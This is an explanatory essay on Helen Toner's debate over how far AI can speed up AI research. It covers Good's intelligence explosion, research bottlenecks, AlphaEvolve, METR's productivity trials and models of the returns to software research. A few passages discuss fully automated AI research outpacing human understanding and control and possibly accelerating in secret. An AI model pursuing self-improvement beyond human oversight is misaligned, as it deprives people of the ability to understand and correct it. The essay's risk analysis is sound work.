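# Helen Toner on how much AI can improve AI

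## The question Toner posed and the two answers to it

How much AI can improve AI is an old question that has recently become practical, because AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and help build the next generation of systems. One answer is that progress will keep getting faster, because better AI will do more AI research, which will produce better AI. The other is that some part of research will stay slow however good AI becomes, and that this part will limit the overall pace. Helen Toner presented both answers without choosing between them in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), a talk whose transcript is dated 30 May. An edited version, her essay *Unresolved debates about the future of AI* (2025), appeared on 30 June in her Substack newsletter, Rising Tide.

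Toner has worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, since its founding. She became its interim executive director in 2025 and formerly sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*. A run of AI news that supported opposite conclusions prompted her talk. In 2022 there were headlines about deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, hitting a wall, and then ChatGPT came out. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was struggling to get better results from larger models. On the same day, by Toner's account, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason step by step, and the well-known sceptic François Chollet called its score on his ARC-AGI puzzles a significant breakthrough. In April 2025 two long forecasts came out. One treated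 AI as a normal technology that would spread as earlier ones had, and the other described a radically transformed world within a few years. Toner thought there was some truth in both.

### Three debates in place of a forecast

To address the disagreement, Toner broke it into three technical debates. One is about how far the current paradigm can go, and whether researchers can keep improving today's language models or will have to try a different approach. Another is about how much AI can improve AI. The last is about whether future AI systems will still be tools, which people pick up and put down, or will turn into something more like a self-sustaining process with goals of its own. Because the question about AI improving AI is one of three, it gets only a few minutes of a short talk. Toner sketches the positions more than she argues for them, and several steps need filling in.

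She left out two questions that take up much of the public argument: when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive, and how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe, which people in the field call "P(doom)". She told the audience that both are "not as productive". She did not defend this at length, but her reason is probably that a date for AGI depends on many separate beliefs. Someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2045 may disagree about whether language models are running out of room to improve, whether AI can do research, or only what counts as AGI, and comparing the two dates will not show which. If they have a crux, a question whose answer would change what people on both sides believe, they at least know where to look.

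The three debates are connected, though. A person could think that language models will stall well short of human ability and still expect rapid progress, if those models first become good enough at research to find whatever comes next. Someone very optimistic about language models could also think that AI research will still need people. How much AI can improve AI affects the forecast in either case, so there is good reason to treat it separately.

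### Good's argument and Toner's condition

The fast answer goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In a paper written in 1964 and published the next year, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any ..." (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could then do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

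The first part of this is nearly true by definition, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. The step from one better machine to an explosion is doubtful. Each generation would have to improve on the last by enough, and quickly enough, for the gains to build on each other, and a lack of intelligence would have to be the only thing holding back the design work. Good's argument as quoted does not establish either condition.

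Toner restated the idea with its missing assumption included. If AI can do everything that AI researchers and engineers do, she said, then the feedback loop follows naturally and "everything is just limited by, for example, the available computing power". If something else slows the work down, the steep curve may never come. Computing power, or compute, means the chips and machine time that companies use to train AI models, run them and test new ideas on them. For the loop to follow, AI would have to take over AI research and development, or AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a CSET workshop, defines AI R&D as the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data and improving chips as well as inventing new training methods.

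Her condition is weaker than Good's. His machine had to outdo people at everything, while hers only has to match an AI company's staff at their own jobs. It could start the loop even if it were poor at diplomacy or drug design. Toner also qualifies Good's "unquestionably" by conceding that even a fully automated research process would run into a limit in compute. She uses "intelligence explosion" to mean very rapid growth that lasts as long as the loop keeps strengthening, which need not be forever.

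The word "everything" makes the condition strict. Toner thought the loop was already starting to show. She mentioned a Google system that had slightly sped up the training of Google's own models, researchers' estimates of their own productivity gains, and a coding tool whose code was mostly written by AI. In all of these cases, people were still running the research. She returned to the point in February 2026, in an interview for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*. She said that even if the best human researchers each managed a fleet of AI researchers, the massive loop would not happen as long as those people had to digest the results and think them through. Research might go much faster than before, but no faster than people could read, understand and decide.

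In the same interview she split the debate into two questions: whether AI replaces all of what human researchers do or only part of it, and, if it replaces all of it, how soon other bottlenecks slow progress. The split is useful because "bottleneck" refers to two different things in these arguments. Some bottlenecks would keep people in the research process, while others, such as a shortage of compute, could slow research even after AI had replaced every human researcher.

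### The bottlenecks

The slow answer is based on the obstacles Toner listed in the talk. She ordered them roughly from present to future, and each one starts to matter once AI has overcome the one before.

Toner began with the mistakes that AI coding and research tools make. People have to check the tools' output by reading the code, running tests, and making sure the tests themselves work. She called this the big bottleneck of the moment and a large part of the reason researchers were reporting only moderate productivity gains. Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours by hand, and a tool does it in one hour but leaves six hours of checking. The engineer saves only three hours. Making the tool more reliable would help more than making it faster, because most of the remaining time is spent on checking.

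Even if errors become rare, a system that only writes code and carries out fairly simple instructions may still lack what Toner called "research taste or judgment", the sense of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Without it, she said, AI could not automate the whole cycle of research and engineering. Taste matters in AI research partly because a company can think of far more experiments than it has the compute to run. A system that could carry out any of them perfectly, but could not tell which were promising, would use that compute on bad ideas. People still supply much of this judgment. AISI's *Technical primer*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026, describes AI systems proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

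Toner's last candidate was the need for real-world experiments, or for putting a system to work in an actual company to find out what works, which might slow down even an AI with good taste. A coding model can get feedback from a test that runs in seconds, but learning whether a model is useful to an insurance office over several months takes about that long. This is probably the hardest of her obstacles to remove by making AI cleverer, because the delay comes from outside the research process. It is less clear how much it would slow AI R&D in particular, since most experiments on AI models happen inside computers and an AI company can try things out in its own organisation.

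Two other bottlenecks now in the debate were either absent from the talk or had a different role in it. In the talk, Toner mentioned compute only as what would limit progress after AI had taken over all the research. In the 2026 report, Toner and colleagues add that a shortage of compute could hold back the automation itself, so that a company might never reach that point. They also add "last-mile" data, the large amounts of data from a particular real-world task that a model may need before it does that task well. Toner did discuss data in the talk, but as a reason for optimism in the debate about the current paradigm, because when people use AI products, companies get data they can use to train better ones. In the report, the need for last-mile data mainly limits what AI can do outside AI companies. Those companies are well placed to gather data on their own research, so they could conceivably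 automate all of it and still have systems that do poorly in other industries.

### Wait and see

After listing the obstacles, Toner asked how sure anyone can be that AI will never take over these parts of the work as well. "I'm not 100% sure," she said, and called it "a wait-and-see situation". The doubt is fair, because each obstacle that keeps people in the process is also a task, and AI companies are trying to automate tasks. For example, AI systems can check other systems' code, and a model might learn taste from enough records of past experiments.

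Her reply, though, shows only that the sceptics have not proved their case. The full loop requires AI to get past every serious obstacle, so a single one could prevent it, but only by holding indefinitely. An obstacle that lasts five years delays the loop without ruling it out. Neither position is correct by default, and suspending judgment seems reasonable given the evidence she had in May 2025.

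It is less certain that waiting will settle the matter in time to be useful. Toner said in the talk that "time will tell", but by February 2026 she was less comfortable with that. At the CSET workshop in July 2025, researchers with sharply opposed expectations had looked for the first point where their predictions would differ, and found that they expected much the same developments through 2026 and 2027. She was glad they agreed on something, but told Cognitive Revolution that this meant it would be hard to know in advance whether AI was heading into a self-improving loop.

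Toner gave her own leaning in that interview. One of the hosts, Nathan Labenz, suggested that progress might level off well above human ability, and she called this "pretty close to my default expectation". She pictured progress as an S-shaped curve and asked how long the slow start lasts, how steep the middle is, and how high the top is. People who expect an explosion tend to answer short, steep and high, while their opponents tend to answer long, gradual and low. Toner thought the start was looking short, but she wanted people to pay more attention to mixed cases, such as a steep climb to a low ceiling or a gradual climb to a high one. An S-shaped curve leaves room for both answers to her question, because the loop could run for a while and carry AI past human researchers before a bottleneck stopped it.

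Toner is uncertain about the outcome, but the attempt still worries her. She told TIME that the idea of the world's richest companies trying to fully automate AI R&D deserves "a 'what the fuck' reaction". *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a March 2026 issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, quoted the remark. The companies have been open about their aim, and OpenAI has set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Toner can find that aim alarming without predicting that they will achieve it, because alarm depends on how bad success could be as well as on how likely it is.

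The 2026 report gives two reasons for concern. As AI did more of the research, people would understand and control less of it, and they would have less time to react to each new capability. The workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but Toner and colleagues report a broad consensus that one is possible and that this warrants preparation now. At the time, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, put the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2026 at 10 percent, according to Transformer. Someone who accepted that figure would have thought it unlikely that year but would still have had good reason to want governments to prepare for it.

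## The evidence Toner cited and what it could show

Toner cited the Google system, the productivity gains researchers reported and the coding tool written mostly by AI as signs that the loop was already starting. All three show AI contributing to AI research, but none shows whether each model's help makes the next model better at helping.

### A 1 percent saving at Google

The Google system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced about two weeks before the talk. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary coding agent that improves programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function, which is code that runs and scores any candidate program. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model (the team used two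 versions of Google's Gemini) proposes edits. The system applies them, runs and scores the new program, stores it if it is promising, and repeats the process. Because the scores come from running the code, wrong suggestions waste some compute but are not kept.

The team used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training by improving a kernel, which is a small program that performs one operation over and over and is tuned to a particular chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices, which it must split into tiles that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tile sizes and timed each candidate on Google's own chips. The search used half of the matrix shapes the team had collected, and the team kept the other half to check that the rule worked on new ones. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the winning rule than with the rule human experts had designed, and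 Gemini's overall training time fell by 1 percent.

The gain shrank so much because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training time. If "23 percent faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, the kernel's running time fell by about 19 percent. For that to cut total training time by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 percent of it. Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 percent. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

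Toner pointed out that 1 percent is a lot of money when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It is still a small gain for one turn of a feedback loop. Google would need 69 successive savings of that size to halve its training time, and nearly all of them would have to come from somewhere other than this kernel. Novikov and colleagues also report a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the computing capacity across Google's fleet, and a 32 percent speed-up of a kernel for running finished models.

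The saving in labour may matter more for Toner's question than the saving in training time. Tuning the kernel took days of automated search instead of several months of engineers' work (or "weeks", in the announcement by Google DeepMind (2025)), which frees the engineers for other work. AlphaEvolve also did worse on a mathematical task when the team gave it only a small language model, so a better Gemini should make a better AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues did not measure the reverse effect, how much better Gemini gets because its training takes 1 percent less time, but it is probably very small.

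They acknowledge that the method needs a program that can score the result, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. Kernel speed is an ideal target because a timer can measure it. There is no comparable way to measure whether a new training idea deserves a month of compute. In this project, people also chose the problems and defined success.

### What researchers reported and what METR measured

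The productivity estimates came from Ajeya Cotra, who had been informally surveying machine-learning researchers and engineers. Toner reported that junior staff thought AI tools made them 10 to 150 percent more productive, while senior staff thought the gain was 2 to 30 percent. She did not say how many people Cotra had talked to or what they had counted as productivity. The difference between the groups is plausible, since someone who mostly writes scripts has more work to hand to AI than someone who decides what to test. If this explains the difference, AI was helping least with decisions about research direction.

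All these figures depend on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial that tested how well developers know this, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the assignment, using AI to write longer code or split one job into several could not inflate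 the result.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent cut and machine-learning specialists a 38 percent cut. The developers' forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly good, but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. This fits Toner's view that checking was the main bottleneck at the time.

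The developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Cotra's respondents made an error of the same size, a reported gain of 30 percent would really be a loss of 13 percent, while a reported gain of 150 percent would still be a gain of 68 percent. The same error may not apply to them. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' deep familiarity with their projects, and the size and age of those projects, contributed to the slowdown. A researcher writing a short script for a new experiment works under different conditions. The trial does not show that AI slowed Cotra's researchers down, but it does make the smaller gains they reported very weak evidence.

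The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time (with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

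By then many developers did not want to work without AI, which made the experiment's results unreliable. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long any one task had taken. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than the measured one, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of the speed-up's size.

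METR (2026) also went back to asking people, surveying 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much more value they produced with AI. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. Gains in value and speed can differ a good deal. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes that would have taken days by hand, but without AI they might never have built it. Asking about value suits Toner's purposes better than asking about speed, though the answers are still self-reports.

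### Code written by Claude

Toner's last example came from a podcast, where the lead engineer of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, said that Claude had written around 80 percent of the tool's own code. This is the most striking of her numbers but probably the least informative about speed. It concerns one product, whose makers had good reason to use it heavily. More importantly, the share of code Claude wrote doesn't show how much of the work it did. Compilers, the programs that translate programmers' code into instructions for a chip, write practically all of the world's machine code, yet programmers still have a lot of work to do.

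What one team at Anthropic was reporting in the spring of 2025 had become normal across the company a year later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published in June 2026, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

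The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the amount had hardly changed. Anthropic concedes that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and ignores quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output with Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, compared with no AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings on self-reports. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably not have had an engineer spend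 four years on them.

Favaro and Clark also describe tests that come closer to research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Like AlphaEvolve's kernel, the result can be scored by timing the code, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up in real-world training. In a test of judgment, models suggested the next step at 129 points where a researcher had taken a detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. At 127 other points, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of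 the time.

### From more code to faster progress

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research output. Kwa (2026) models output as the product of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and discussing results. The simplest version of the model weights each input by the share of time researchers spent on it before AI. Kwa assumes an even split, which makes output proportional to the square root of code times the square root of the rest. If code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

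A natural worry is that this depends on how well code can stand in for other work. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers with fast coding tools will move their hours into thinking, and if code is a good substitute they will move their hours into coding. Kwa therefore varied the "elasticity of substitution", a number that is higher the more easily one input replaces the other, while keeping the rise in code at eightfold. The equations give these results:

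| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.7 times |
| 1 (the simplest version) | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.8 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.9 times |

The answer hardly changes, but this assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. The second assumption looks doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, which lowers the gain in research output to about 2.1 times. Nate Rush, who co-led that trial, thinks the true rise in useful code could be nearer 2.5 times, because AI code is wordier and much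 of it has little value. The simplest version of the model would then give a gain of only 1.6 times. Kwa points out that the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the job, and still thinks the gain from coding agents is probably above 2 times, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree.

Making researchers more productive does not speed up AI progress by the same amount either, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that, if compute stays fixed, the pace of progress rises with researcher productivity to the power 0.55. By that rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, and Rush's more sceptical numbers would give about 1.3 times. Either speedup would be remarkable for tools this new, but both are far below a factor of eight.

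These estimates also measure how much AI helps at one moment, but a feedback loop depends on how that help changes over time. On Anthropic's chart, code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so newer models seem to help more. The chart cannot show how much older models helped to improve the newer ones, because Anthropic was also adding compute and its researchers had their own ideas.

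Favaro and Clark write that even if Claude never develops good research taste, a conservative reading of their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each person can steer far more work than before. They argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good argument for faster research, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would compound, because people who can each steer ten times as much work may produce much more without the next model raising that number again. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

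Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the "normal technology" forecast that Toner mentioned, separates the steps more carefully. In a September 2026 note on his Substack account, aisnakeoil, he describes a chain from delegating tasks to automating them, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) and finally an intelligence explosion. He argues that no step guarantees the next. A researcher who delegates a task may still have to check the result. AI may do every task that people can specify but leave them the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. And an automated process may produce more experiments without better ideas, especially if everyone relies on similar models.

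Narayanan's main evidence is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster, they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same pattern in AI research. The precedent may not fully apply, because AI companies can test a new model against the last one much more easily than a software company can tell whether its customers are better off. Narayanan would probably answer that real scientific progress becomes clear only in hindsight, so a company can end up optimising for whatever it can measure.

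Toner's examples all concern the early steps of the chain. Claude's share of the code is evidence that people are delegating work to AI. AlphaEvolve automated one narrow task from start to finish and made training slightly cheaper. Cotra's interviews were about faster work, which may not have meant faster progress. Evidence about the later steps would have to show that successive models are improving at an increasing rate and that AI's own help is causing the increase.

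## Models of how the feedback loop could run or stall

People can see the same signs that AI is speeding up AI research and expect opposite outcomes, because they make different assumptions about how research changes as AI takes over more of it. This happened at the CSET workshop in July 2025, where people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society held closed discussions for a day and a half. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues found that the two groups easily talked past each other, so in their workshop report they described four models to make the differing assumptions explicit.

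### The four models

In the productivity-multiplier model, AI does a growing share of the research. At first its share is small and raises productivity by perhaps 20 percent. As AI takes on more complex tasks, the gain grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Tasks that AI cannot yet do delay progress only temporarily, because faster research soon produces systems that can do them. People gradually drop out of the process, and AI progress becomes explosive.

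In the same model, the feedback loop can also fizzle out. AI again takes over more and more of the work, but the extra research does not improve AI enough to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early. This happens because progress becomes too hard to find for the gains to compound, whoever does the research, and not because a particular task resists automation.

In the Amdahl's law model, there are some tasks that AI remains unable to do. AI might write all the code and run all the experiments while people still have to think up new research programmes or operate the data centres. Research speeds up to a manageable pace and then goes only as fast as people can do their tasks.

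People also stay in the process in the expanding pie model, but for a different reason. Whenever AI takes over some of the research, further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very rapid, because people keep moving to new work instead of holding up the old. Toner and colleagues adapted their drawings of this model and the Amdahl model from Sayash Kapoor, who took part in the workshop and wrote the "normal technology" forecast with Narayanan.

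### The work that AI leaves over

Amdahl's law, which also explains why a faster kernel barely changed Gemini's training time, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that went to tasks AI now does, and s is how many times faster AI does them. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work (f = 0.8) ten times as fast (s = 10). Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could go at most 5 times faster.

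The ceiling on the speed-up depends only on the share of the work left to people. If that share falls to 10 percent, the ceiling rises to 10 times, and a speed-up of 1,000 times requires people to be doing less than a thousandth of the original work. People who expect an intelligence explosion can therefore accept Amdahl's law. They disagree with sceptics about whether the human share will keep shrinking.

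*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses this disagreement as a number. In its model, research consists of many tasks that complement each other, so doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Each 1 percent improvement in technology raises the research a unit of compute can do by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. If μ is zero, AI gets faster at what it already does, but the ceiling set by the tasks only people can do stays fixed. The larger μ is, the faster that ceiling rises.

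There is little evidence for estimating such a number. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard or how much those tasks would slow things down.

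### When AI does all the research

Even if AI did all the work, progress could speed up or slow down. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each new improvement may be harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined these opposing effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought. Toner and colleagues refer readers to it for more on explosion and fizzle.

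The outcome depends on the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times AI software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, compute stays fixed and research effort is proportional to software quality, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month.

Suppose r is 1. Each doubling of quality then requires a doubling of all the research done so far, which means twice as much new research as the previous doubling took. The AI workforce has also doubled, so the job takes the same time as before. If r is 2, each doubling needs only about 1.4 times as much new research as the last, and the doubled workforce finishes sooner. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much, and the workforce cannot keep up. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

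| r | New research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5 and 6 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24 and 48 months |

Software takes a little over two years to become eight times as good in the top row, and seven years in the bottom row. If r stayed at 2 forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

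Eth and Davidson both co-wrote that paper, which gives values for r. It relies on historical estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide. One runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and two of the three include values below 1, so the data are compatible with either a fizzle or an explosion.

Chan and colleagues work out what the central values would mean using a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which software quality A improves at a rate of A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. r is λ divided by β. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the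 one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months.

The value of λ looks high. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually expect the pace to less than double, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Setting λ to 1, as in the table, and keeping r at about 1.4 lengthens the 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, so the more important uncertainty is whether r is above 1.

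The main reason for doubt is that Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some software improvements help large training runs a lot and small ones little, so part of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues say this would make r too high for a world of fixed compute, which is what the model describes. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, a rough proxy that could push the estimate either way. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including those could raise r.

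### Compute and training time

The simple model assumes that more AI researchers can make progress without more compute for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether research labour can replace compute, using figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. The more a company increases its compute per employee in response to such a change, the more easily labour and compute can replace each other.

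Their first model treats compute as a plain quantity and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour easily replaces compute. Their second model measures compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments need more compute as the models grow. The same data then give an elasticity of about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't speed up would limit progress, but that part would be experiments instead of human work. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for training the largest models by the same proportion.

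The second result rests on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which only 10 percent of R&D compute went to final training runs. The two figures may not define research compute in the same way, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about research compute, the quantity that matters most here.

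Much also depends on whether AI can learn more from small experiments. Researchers already use trends from small models to predict how larger ones will behave. If AI systems are no better at this than people, the limit on large experiments stays the same. If they keep getting better at it, they would learn more from each unit of compute, and the limit would loosen. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed.

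Training time could also slow the feedback loop, since large training runs can take three months or more. In the example with r at 2, the sixth doubling would take only about two months, less time than one such run. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving an existing model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given ability with a shorter run, but they don't know how much either would help. A company that uses its efficiency gains to shorten training also cannot use the same gains to train a better model.

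The loop might also run for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that one may accelerate for some time, but total compute use can never fall by more than half. Spurts are likely in work that is easy to test, such as making finished models run faster. Designing new architectures is harder to test and may benefit less. They roughly estimate that the current loop is too weak to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

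### Fast research and slow effects elsewhere

Explosive progress in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy at the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce value elsewhere. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI might surpass people at improving algorithms while it still lacks the data to surpass them in other work. Mathematics and most coding would probably speed up along with AI research, though, because they are also easy to check.

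The workshop participants disagreed about how wide the gap would be between AI's ability at AI research and its ability at other work. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought it would need costly last-mile data for each new field. OpenAI, for example, has sent engineers to work directly with farmers in Iowa in a project with the tractor maker John Deere.

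Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two properties of future systems. One is sample efficiency, or how well a system learns a new task from little data. A very sample-efficient AI might learn a job from a few examples, as a new employee does, and would not need much last-mile data. The other is how much a system would depend on serial experimentation, in which researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. In many fields, even the best experts can't find an answer by thinking alone. An AI chemist might plan an experiment in a second and then wait a week for the reaction. Simulation already avoids this problem for many robotics tasks, and some materials laboratories now run experiments automatically, but it is unclear how many other fields could do the same.

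If future systems need a lot of data or many slow experiments, the effects of automated AI research on the world will lag behind the automation itself. That could give governments time to respond, provided they know the automation is happening. Toner and colleagues also warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating outside the companies, in which case a lag would make the change harder to see coming.

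A slow spread could also hold back the loop itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. A company whose systems excelled at AI research but little else might earn less from them and so have to rely more on software improvements.

### Why new evidence may not settle the matter

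The workshop's least expected finding was that more data might not bring the two sides together. Toner and colleagues concluded that each side can explain why events that seem to contradict its view are only temporary.

One example given for the slow side was that leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone expecting fast progress could answer that the models only lacked good software for controlling a computer and would catch up quickly once they had it. Models have since become much better at using computers, which fits that answer. But the sceptic can reply that computer use was always going to be automated, because it is easy to tell whether a click worked, and can point to some other weakness.

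As AI takes over more research tasks, optimists expect each newly automated task to speed up the automation of the rest. Sceptics can say that companies first automate the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on those only brings AI to the hard ones sooner. If no serious bottleneck has appeared, there may not be one, or AI may not have reached it yet.

The models show why this is more than stubbornness. When AI does 80 percent of the original work ten times as fast, the Amdahl and explosion models both give a speed-up of 3.6 times. They differ only in what happens to the remaining 20 percent. The optimists' prediction is also hard to test early. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brings together people from both sides. In it, the *AI 2027* side, which forecasts fast progress, says that progress will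 accelerate rapidly "around the time that AIs automate AI research". Steady progress before then is therefore no evidence against their forecast.

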